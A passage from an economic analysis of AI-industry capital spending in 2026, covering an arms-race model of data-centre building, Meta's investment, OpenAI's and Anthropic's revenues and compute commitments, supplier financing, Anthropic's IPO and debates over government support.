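Fear of falling behind causes harm between 29% and 62%. Above 62%, expected revenue would justify the same construction even if both companies were certain to build, so an observer could not tell whether fear or revenue motivated it. The AI industry may be in this upper range in 2026, when computing is scarce.

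Buntz adds a personal motive that the game leaves out. An executive who overspends along with everyone else can point out that the whole industry made the same mistake, but one who wrongly held back has no such excuse. Executives may therefore fear falling behind more than their shareholders should. This probably matters less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls the company and doesn't have to worry about being fired.

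### Spending to the limit

The game allows only one size of data centre. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (Kuhle, 2026) lets spending vary and finds that companies may spend as much as they can borrow. The model is mainly about people paying for education, but Kuhle also applies it to companies training AI models.

The model assumes that earnings rise exponentially with skill, so that each extra point is worth more than the last. Someone who spends I on training expects to gain:

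A × e^(cμ + c²σ²/2) − I

Here μ is the average skill that training produces, σ measures how uncertain the result is, c is how strongly earnings respond to skill, and A sets the general level of earnings. If skill rises with the logarithm of spending, earnings rise in proportion to I^c. When c is 0.8, doubling spending multiplies earnings by about 1.7, so returns diminish and there is a best amount to spend. When c is 1.2, doubling spending multiplies earnings by about 2.3. Each dollar then earns more than the one before, so the company keeps spending until it can't borrow more.

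A company in that position would spend to its limit even without a rival, so heavy borrowing alone is not evidence of fear. Kuhle adds rivalry in a separate version of the model, where part of the reward comes from being better than everyone else. One company's gain is then partly another's loss, and they all overspend. For example, if c is 0.8 and half of the return to skill depends on beating rivals, each company spends about 3.2 times what would be best for the group.

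Kuhle supports the comparison with AI by noting that Google planned capital expenditure of $185 billion for 2026, after a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025. But the paper does not estimate c for AI companies, so it does not show whether they face diminishing returns. Meta had also not spent to its limit in October, since it still had large savings.

### Is the fear justified?

Fear of falling behind can rest on a sound estimate of lost revenue. Meta's advertising brings in almost $240 billion a year. If a rival's AI agents started choosing products for people, advertisers might have less reason to pay Meta. Losing a fifth of that business would cost Meta $48 billion a year, slightly more than the $45 billion that its 2026 spending has to earn. The spending would then make sense for Meta's shareholders even if it brought in no new customers, provided it prevented the loss. It might not prevent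 it, because Meta's own shopping agents could also reduce the value of its advertisements, as Wallace notes.

So far, being behind has not visibly hurt Meta. In July, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (Tangermann, 2026) described the company as practically absent from the race to build frontier models, yet its advertising revenue had just grown 27%. Li told investors that Meta's billions of users would let it offer valuable AI products whether or not its models were at the frontier. This weakens the case for spending heavily on frontier models, though not for spending on the AI that selects posts and advertisements. Rival agents may also still hurt Meta later.

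Companies may be able to wait and buy later. Suppose a company in the game could rent computing once demand proved strong, so that the delay would cost it 20 of its existing business instead of 200. At even odds, waiting while a rival built would cost it 10 on average, less than the 15 it would lose by building. One company would then build and the other would wait. The race therefore depends on the belief that late entrants lose a lot, which at even odds means more than 30.

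A company can also delay part of its investment. Buildings and power make up about a third of a data centre's cost, so suppose each company spends 35 on them first and spends the other 65 on chips only if demand is strong. If strong and weak demand are equally likely and both companies do this, each expects to gain 7.5 instead of losing 15. Meta plans something similar for 2028 and later. Li said it was securing land and power but waiting to decide on chips until it knew more about demand. For 2026 and 2027, however, Meta is building as much capacity as it can, because it considers early capacity more valuable.

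Intel shows how badly spending to catch up can go. It had fallen behind its Asian rivals when Pat Gelsinger took over as chief executive in 2021. "We are overinvesting," Gelsinger said that year, calling it a deliberate choice. Capital expenditure rose from about $14 billion in 2020 to $25 billion in 2022. Intel then made technical mistakes, and the chip market changed. Fitch reported in late 2025 that Intel's free cash flow had been negative in 11 of the previous 14 quarters. The company sold assets, suspended its dividend and removed Gelsinger, and the US government took a 10% stake.

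Intel started with a strong balance sheet and more than $21 billion of yearly free cash flow, but these did not protect it from the consequences. This does not prove that Intel should have spent less in 2021. It was in trouble because it had already fallen behind, and Fitch accepts that the expansion may have been the right decision at the time. Meta is also in a better position than Intel was, because its main business is growing quickly.

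### What could stop the race

Sales would have to be very disappointing to make the companies stop building. In the game, building stops being profitable for the two companies combined when the probability of strong demand falls below 62%, but both keep building until it falls below 29%. Between 24% and 29%, each might stop if it expected the other to stop. This fits the prediction that companies acting out of fear will cut spending only after a main rival does.

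More expensive credit would not necessarily reduce spending. At even odds, the cost of the data centre would have to rise from 100 to more than 160 before a company would hold back if its rival was waiting, and to more than 185 if its rival was building. A lender who refuses to lend can stop a company much sooner, but only if the company cannot pay from its own profits.

Shareholders are worried about Meta's spending but have little power to stop it. On 21 October 2026 Meta reported higher revenue than analysts had expected, and its shares rose as much as 7% in after-hours trading. The next day they closed 7% lower. Phillips reported that Meta had raised the bottom of its spending range, declined to give a figure for 2027 and said it would "continue investing aggressively". A New Mexico judge had also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over a privacy scandal, but that news came out before the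 after-hours rise, so it probably does not explain the whole fall.

Investors reacted very differently to Meta's plan to sell spare computing capacity. Its shares rose 15% in the week it presented the plan, according to *Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word* (Dina, 2026). Investors seem to object more to spending that has no outside customer than to spending itself.

Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force a change. Meta is creating a new class of non-voting shares, which it can sell to raise money without weakening his control. Existing shareholders will receive one non-voting share for each share they own. Zuckerberg could sell some of his to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires without giving up votes. Investors can still refuse to buy new shares, but that will matter only if Meta needs their money.

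The most direct solution would be for both companies in the game to promise to wait, which would spare each an expected loss of 15. But each could then expect to gain 60 by breaking the promise, so they would need a way to check on each other. Quarterly accounts show spending, though only months after a company has placed its orders.

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

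Courts are suspicious of agreements to produce less because customers usually end up paying more. The game does not include those customers. Two companies that both wait avoid an expected loss, but if demand turns out to be strong, customers go without computing they would have paid for. A slowdown meant to prevent accidents has a different purpose, but it could restrict supply in the same way.

An agreement also has to include every company that could build on a similar scale. Meta was not among the companies sued. If its rivals slowed down and Meta did not, they would be in the position of the company that waits while its rival builds.

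## OpenAI and Anthropic: commitments made ahead of sales

Unlike the hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic have no older, profitable business to pay for data centres. Their money comes from AI customers and investors, so disappointing AI sales would hurt them first. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue more than covered its computing costs, while OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs. Both labs plan to spend many times what they earn, and OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn.

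### The two labs' accounts

Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in the next few weeks. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on these filings, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and slightly more than that in the third quarter alone. OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from journalists who have seen documents or spoken to people who know its finances. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects most of OpenAI's third-quarter figures.

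| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Cash flow | $6.6 billion from operations in nine months | −$45 billion expected for 2026 |
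| Cash and short-term investments, end of September | $132 billion | More than $130 billion |

OpenAI's revenue would be somewhat higher under Anthropic's accounting. The adjusted results exclude some costs, which for Anthropic are share-based pay and donations. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports OpenAI's unadjusted loss.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but about $94 billion of that cost it no cash. The main cause was convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender paid $1 billion for a note that can now be exchanged for $5 billion of shares, the company records a $4 billion loss because its shares have risen in value.

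The operating loss is more informative about the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

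Anthropic measures its efficiency by dividing revenue by its total spending on computing and infrastructure. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that this ratio rose from 0.69 at the end of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company bases its statement that it earns over two dollars for each dollar of computing on the second-quarter figure. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, mostly because short-term computing was expensive.

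Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, but only $2.4 billion of that went to running its models for paying customers, according to Kahn. Most of the rest went to developing new models. The existing products are therefore very profitable, and Anthropic is expensive to run because it is trying to build the next ones before its competitors do.

Anthropic has so far used little of its investors' money. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used about $10 billion. OpenAI expects to use more than four times that in 2026 alone.

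### OpenAI's sales stop growing

OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in a weak second quarter, falling behind Anthropic's for the first time, then rose by nearly 50% in the third. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, attributes the recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents. By the end of September, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion under the stricter of the two accounting methods that caused confusion in October.

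Two months later, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion. That was about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The shortfall implies a target of about $62 billion. People close to the company partly blamed its newest model, GPT-6.2, which some early testers disliked. Neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped, according to 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

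Quarterly revenue can still rise when the annualised figure is flat. If OpenAI sells at a pace of $50 billion a year throughout the fourth quarter, it will book $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third. Among its newer sources of income, advertising in ChatGPT has reached an annualised $3 billion, and the annualised pace of sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter.

Two poor months at one lab also do not show that customers want less AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to about $80 billion in October, and Google and Amazon both released models in late autumn that customers received well. Some of the growth OpenAI missed may have gone to rivals. That would leave the industry's total sales intact but would not help suppliers that have built data centres specifically for OpenAI.

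OpenAI has $130 billion, which would last almost three years at this year's rate of spending. But in a July presentation to investors, the company projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash over the years ahead (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That is about $150 billion more than it has.

### What the labs have promised to buy

Journalists' totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because the October prospectus left the overall total blank, so reporters added up the parts they thought relevant. The earliest count comes from a Reuters report on a confidential draft, which KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds up contracts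 by the year they begin. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the newest total, from the amendment of 10 November.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Cloud contracts and chip leases with six partners | KSL |
| 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud contracts only | Kahn |
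| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts and chip leases | Kahn |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion starting in 2026–27, the rest in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| 27 October | $630 billion | Seven cloud contracts and equipment leases | Tully |
| 28 October | Roughly $800 billion | An estimate of all compute commitments | Mowshowitz |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones and leases yet to begin | Rijo |
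| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

Two of these totals can be broken down almost exactly. The $518 billion consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with chip designer Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, and a little over $20 billion for chip maker AMD. By late October, the amounts had risen to $114.5 billion for Google, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion for Musk's SpaceX. Together with Amazon's $110 billion, these make up $389.9 billion of Kahn's $475 billion, and smaller providers account for the rest. Kahn's total is lower than September's only because it leaves out the leases.

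Some of this money is more certain than the rest. About 80% of the September total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, and Tully puts the non-cancellable share of the $630 billion at 70%. Anthropic could leave most of the xAI agreements with 90 days' notice. Its Google contract is much stricter: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the cloud companies are paid only as they deliver capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment.

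OpenAI's best-known spending totals are plans that include both contracts and spending it has not yet committed. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion in spending. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the figure had reached $750 billion by 2030 as of July, while Stan found $856 billion in the July presentation. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张) lists some of the contracts behind these plans: $250 billion with Microsoft, for which OpenAI has given no timetable, $138 billion with Amazon over eight years, and six gigawatts of data centres from Oracle, most still under development.

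OpenAI plans to spend more relative to its revenue than Anthropic does, although Anthropic's total is larger, at $900.9 billion against $750 billion. Anthropic's total runs to 2045, and it expects to incur only $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which is between five and six times its annualised revenue. OpenAI's plan for roughly the same period is 15 times its annualised revenue, though it may be easier to cut.

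### Long contracts and short ones

A lab has to reserve computing capacity years in advance, because suppliers need time to build and want a long contract before they borrow. Its customers do not commit that far ahead. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic owed $70.7 billion for computing over the next twelve months.

Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, used this freedom to move much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, Sacra reports. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so a few such decisions could matter. So far, though, the same freedom has worked in Anthropic's favour. By September, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and hardly any of them had to sign a new contract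 to do it.

A hypothetical lab sells $100 billion a year and expects sales to grow by 60% annually. It signs computing contracts worth half of its expected sales, and its other costs take 30% of its actual sales. Growth then falls to 30%.

| Year | Computing owed | Expected sales | Expected profit | Actual sales | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 billion | $160 billion | $32 billion | $130 billion | Profit of $11 billion |
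| 2 | $128 billion | $256 billion | $51 billion | $169 billion | Loss of $10 billion |
| 3 | $205 billion | $410 billion | $82 billion | $220 billion | Loss of $51 billion |

The lab's sales more than double in three years, but it still loses $51 billion in the third. Revenue per dollar of computing falls from $2 to $1.07. The lab remains profitable in the first year, so it might sign further contracts before it recognises the problem.

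Anthropic's actual schedule rises less steeply. After the first $70.7 billion, its commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. If other costs take 30% of sales, roughly their adjusted share in the third quarter, Anthropic needs about $167 billion in annual revenue to cover those commitments, or twice its October pace. If sales stayed at $81 billion a year through 2030, the total shortfall would be about $211 billion. Its September cash and the $81 billion from its November share sale total about $213 billion, so Anthropic could just about cover the shortfall from four years without growth. It could last longer if it cancelled contracts where their terms allow or rented out spare capacity. It would still owe almost $450 billion for the years after 2030.

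This calculation fits Amodei's description in December 2025 of planning around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what the company thought possible, so that it could meet its obligations if demand fell short. That was before Anthropic signed some of its largest contracts, including those with SpaceX, and his planning case may have changed since. The company has also started offering businesses lower prices if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts. Those contracts would shift part of the risk to customers, but $13.8 billion is still a small start.

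Reserving too little computing capacity is also costly. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term rentals in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill, and said they cost significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts. A 13% premium on that $5.0 billion would equal the quarter's entire operating loss. Amodei has also warned that a shortage would send customers to competitors. A lab that cared only about revenue would therefore have good reason to sign long contracts in 2026.

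### Falling prices

AI labs sell tokens, and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If usage had been the same without the cuts, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. OpenAI also cut its prices and grew faster than before, perhaps partly by taking business from Anthropic.

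Customers can also pay less even if list prices stay the same. A million tokens of output cost $50 on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and $10 on its smaller Sonnet 5.5. Once a small model is good enough for a task, a customer who switches spends 80% less, and the lab needs five times as much usage to earn the same revenue. Other customers stop buying finished models for some of their work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own model from one that the Chinese lab Moonshot had released for anyone to use.

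Lower prices do not have to hurt a lab with fixed commitments. Suppose a lab pays $100 million a year for computing that handles 10 billion requests, and charges 2 cents for each, for revenue of $200 million. If its engineers double the number of requests the same chips can handle, it can halve the price and still bring in $200 million, provided customers make twice as many requests. But if a rival halves its price because it has bought newer, cheaper chips, and the lab has to match that price without becoming more efficient, its 10 billion requests bring in $100 million, all of which it owes for computing. A long contract then becomes a burden, much as Global Crossing's older Atlantic cable did once Level 3 could build one for a fraction of the unit cost.

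It is uncertain whether customers will want twice as much. Exponential View found that a 10% price cut raises use by 12–18%. If that pattern also holds for large cuts, halving the price would raise revenue by 5% to 50%. A 5% increase would be far too little for either lab's plans.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. The same announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), included a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing. Amazon and Nvidia are thus investing in OpenAI while also selling it computing, its largest purchase.

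Amazon's deal is vendor financing. Spread evenly, OpenAI's $138 billion contract would cost about $17 billion a year, so Amazon's investment could cover almost three years of payments. In effect, Amazon would be exchanging computing for shares. That is a reasonable trade if the shares keep their value, but otherwise Amazon will have reported billions in sales and received very little for them.

Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes how Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI shrank to the $30 billion stake. In August Nvidia agreed to support the first phase of a data-centre complex for OpenAI in Ohio with as much as $105 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). The first 0.8 gigawatts should open by 2028, and OpenAI can take up to about 8 gigawatts in total.

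Anthropic has similar arrangements. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing, and use, resell and compete with its models. Anthropic also wants to equip its own data centres, and Forlini reports that Broadcom might provide $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Broadcom's part would most resemble Lucent's lending in the telecom boom. The suppliers get little formal power in return, since the holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are mainly business partners, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

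Suppliers have ordinary reasons to invest in customers. They know a customer's orders better than outside investors do, and they share in the gains if the customer grows. Such an investment overstates demand when the customer could not have bought the product without it. A rough test is how much of a lab's spending its own customers cover. Anthropic passes easily, since its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its computing bill and its operations brought in more cash than they used. For now, it holds most of its suppliers' investments as cash.

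In the third quarter, OpenAI's customers paid $10 billion, which covered only 48% of its adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion. Investors covered the rest, and suppliers had provided $80 billion of the $110 billion OpenAI raised in February. People use the computing that OpenAI buys, but many use it for free. Suppliers who treat all of OpenAI's orders as proof of what customers will pay for therefore overestimate that demand, because their own money funds some of the orders.

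When a supplier buys a customer's shares instead of lending to it, the customer is safer because it does not have to repay the money. But the supplier can lose its investment and its largest orders at once. Companies that never invested in OpenAI, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, are also exposed, and their lenders indirectly depend on OpenAI's income. Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and shares while building for AI customers. CoreWeave's free cash flow was −$5.7 billion in the second quarter, with a backlog of about $104 billion.

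### How investors treated the two labs

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. In November the company sold shares to the public at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had proposed. It raised $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The prospectus also allowed existing shareholders to sell, so some of the money may have gone to them.

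Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed just above $97, up 17% on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Landymore values the company at $1.5 trillion at the sale price, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion at the higher closing price, probably because they count different classes of shares. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the sale price.

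OpenAI was having a harder time raising money. It had postponed its listing until 2027 and was raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It completed a first $11 billion, but by early December it was struggling to reach $20 billion, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it wanted. Investors who had put in $110 billion in February were now hesitating.

OpenAI's price may have been part of the problem. At $1.25 trillion, it would be worth 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion, while Anthropic sold shares at 18 to 19 times its own. The multiples are almost equal if OpenAI's revenue is put at $70 billion, a figure closer to Anthropic's way of counting, but OpenAI had much larger losses and, after September, no growth.

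On 4 December, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* reported OpenAI's flat sales, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, while Anthropic's hardly moved. Investors seem to have treated the news as a problem for OpenAI and the companies that depend on it. If they had concluded that demand for AI in general was weakening, they should have sold Anthropic's shares too. Nvidia's fall is harder to interpret because its chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing.

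### The race to automate research

In its prospectus, Anthropic is unusually direct about its fear of falling behind. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that produces better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the November amendment, the company added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

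This would make falling behind more dangerous than it is in most industries. Suppose two labs each improve their models by 10% a quarter, until one automates enough of its research to reach 20%. Two years later, its models would be twice as good as the other lab's, and the gap would still be widening. A lab that believes this will want as much computing power for research as it can get, regardless of what its current customers will pay for.

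Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement alone is weak evidence of what drives the budget. Better evidence is that Anthropic uses a large share of its computing to develop new models. Some of that research would make sense without rivals, but a lab with no competitors could do it more slowly, as Cahn argued about data centres.

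OpenAI raised its spending plans from $600 billion to $750 billion or more by July, just after the quarter in which its growth slowed to 18% and Anthropic overtook it. A company that builds only for expected sales would normally become more cautious after such a quarter, but OpenAI was also short of computing. It still called its supply very insufficient in September, and its revenue jumped in the quarter after the slowdown. The flat sales since then are a cleaner test of whether revenue or fear drives the spending, because OpenAI has also missed a target and investors are reluctant. In early December 박 still put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion. If the company keeps to that figure in its next budget while sales stay flat, fear of Anthropic and Google will explain its spending better than revenue does.

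## Government money and national security, 2025–2026

If AI customers and investors cut back, governments could in principle replace the lost money. The US government's AI budgets are far too small for that, at about 2% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Loan guarantees or tax credits could do much more, but American officials have said since November 2025 that they will not rescue AI companies. Some of these companies have also lost sales because of national security concerns.

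### How much of a private cut the US could replace

A 30% cut in the $720–740 billion that Fitzgerald reports for 2026 would remove about $220 billion a year. The government publishes no single figure for its own AI spending, but two budget requests indicate the scale. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, and civilian agencies asked for about $3.3 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025.

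| Federal money | Amount | Share of a $220 billion cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | 6% |
| Civilian AI research | $3.3 billion | 1.5% |
| Both | $16.7 billion | 8% |
| Both, at four times the size | $66.8 billion | 30% |

Even 8% is too high, because much of the Pentagon's request was for drones and other vehicles rather than data centres, and agencies already have uses for this money. They could make up for a cut in private investment only if their budgets increased.

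Instead of paying for the chips and buildings outright, the government could promise to buy enough computing to make them worth building. In the earlier example, $100 billion of new capacity needed $32 billion of revenue in its first year, so $220 billion of capacity would need about $70 billion. That is more manageable, but the government would have to keep buying for as long as the chips lasted. If private spending stayed low for a second year, supporting another $220 billion of capacity would double the bill to $140 billion.

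The US could afford the $220 billion if Congress wanted to spend it. That is about 0.7% of GDP, or roughly a fifth of the defence budget.

### What each kind of support can do

Government purchases are the closest substitute for lost customers, but they have been small. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The four hyperscalers spend those contracts' maximum total of $800 million in about ten hours. Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1, presumably hoping for larger sales later.

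Loans and guarantees provide more financing for each dollar in the budget. Suppose the government guarantees a $10 billion loan to an AI lab, with a 20% chance of default and half the money recoverable if the lab defaults. The expected loss is $1 billion, and US budget rules generally require an agency to count only that expected loss as the cost. At this rate, guaranteeing $220 billion of loans would cost $22 billion up front. But AI borrowers would probably run into financial trouble at the same time. If 60% of the loans defaulted, the government would lose $66 billion.

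So far, federal lending connected with AI has mostly gone to electricity projects. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. Private companies have guaranteed much larger sums for data centres, including $98.5 billion by Alphabet.

The government can also give companies new money by buying their shares, but its best-known stake brought in little. In August 2025 it bought 9.9% of Intel, plus warrants (rights to buy more shares later), for $8.9 billion. All of that money came from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, which Intel had expected to receive without giving up any shares.

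Intel announced a "historic agreement", but papers from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that its board had little choice. Primack (2026) reports in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Board papers also warned that refusing would have consequences, and mentioned help finding customers as a possible benefit of having a friend in the administration. Intel was short of orders, so such help could be worth more than the grants.

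The government's Intel stake has been profitable but volatile. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values it at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. The government's paper profit fell from about $52 billion to $15 billion in under five months. As a shareholder, the government has its own reason to want the share price to recover.

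The government's other holdings range down to small mining firms, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. President Trump has also suggested that the government buy a stake in Nvidia. By 1 December he had not raised the idea with the company, and nobody had given a size or price, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned against it. Nvidia is very profitable and doesn't need the money, so a stake would give the government influence without paying for any data centres.

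Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's Altman suggested leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to American public funds. At OpenAI's proposed valuation of $1.25 trillion, selling the government 5% would raise about $63 billion, enough to cover the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 and much of 2027, but giving the shares away would raise nothing. It might still help a lab, because a government that owned part of the company would lose money if it failed. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public owners as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

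Every company that builds AI infrastructure can already get tax relief, but profitable ones benefit most. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. On $60 billion of chips, at a 21% tax rate, that saves $12.6 billion upfront instead of $2.1 billion a year for six years. At an 8% annual cost of capital, getting the savings earlier is worth about $2.1 billion, or 3.5% of the price of the chips. A lab gains nothing until it has taxable profit.

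A tax credit would have a much larger effect. Builders of American chip factories can claim 35% of their investment, and they can receive it in cash even if they owe no tax. OpenAI asked the government to extend this credit to AI data centres. In the $100 billion example, a credit on the whole investment would reduce the revenue needed in the first year by 24%, from $32 billion to about $24 billion. The four hyperscalers would still be spending about $510 billion a year after a 30% cut, and a credit on that amount would cost about $180 billion a year. Of the measures the industry has asked for, this one could come closest to replacing the lost money.

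Government help with power and permits costs the budget little and is valuable while computing is scarce. If a finished $41 billion data centre sits without electricity for a year, an owner whose capital costs 8% loses $3.3 billion in returns alone. But faster permits do not create demand for computing, and if demand fell short, they could worsen the glut by letting more capacity open.

Rescue after failure is harder to price in advance, and it does not always begin with a federal decision. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes how one could happen through life insurance. Private credit firms hold a lot of AI debt, and many of their parent companies own life insurers, which can buy that debt. If the borrowers default and an insurer fails, state guaranty funds, financed by other insurers, pay its policyholders up to a state cap. The funds protect people's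 savings rather than AI companies, but they may make AI loans easier to sell, because policyholders have less reason to ask what their insurer owns.

### The dispute over a backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She withdrew the remark the same day. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

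David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). He argued that the US had at least five major companies building frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. He did offer to make permits and power generation easier, according to *David Sacks Responds To OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quotes other, unnamed officials who said that a backstop was not being considered and that there were no plans to consider one.

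Senator Elizabeth Warren was not convinced. In a letter of 18 November, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she pointed out that OpenAI had written to the White House on 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke. Besides the wider tax credit, OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government support industries it needs for security. Warren suspected OpenAI of tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that officials would have to save it.

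Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres and had discussed them only for American chip factories. OpenAI would still benefit from a guarantee for a chip factory, even if it borrowed none of the money itself, because the guarantee would lower the price or increase the supply of the chips it buys. But companies in many industries ask for subsidies, and asking does not prove that a company plans to become too big to fail.

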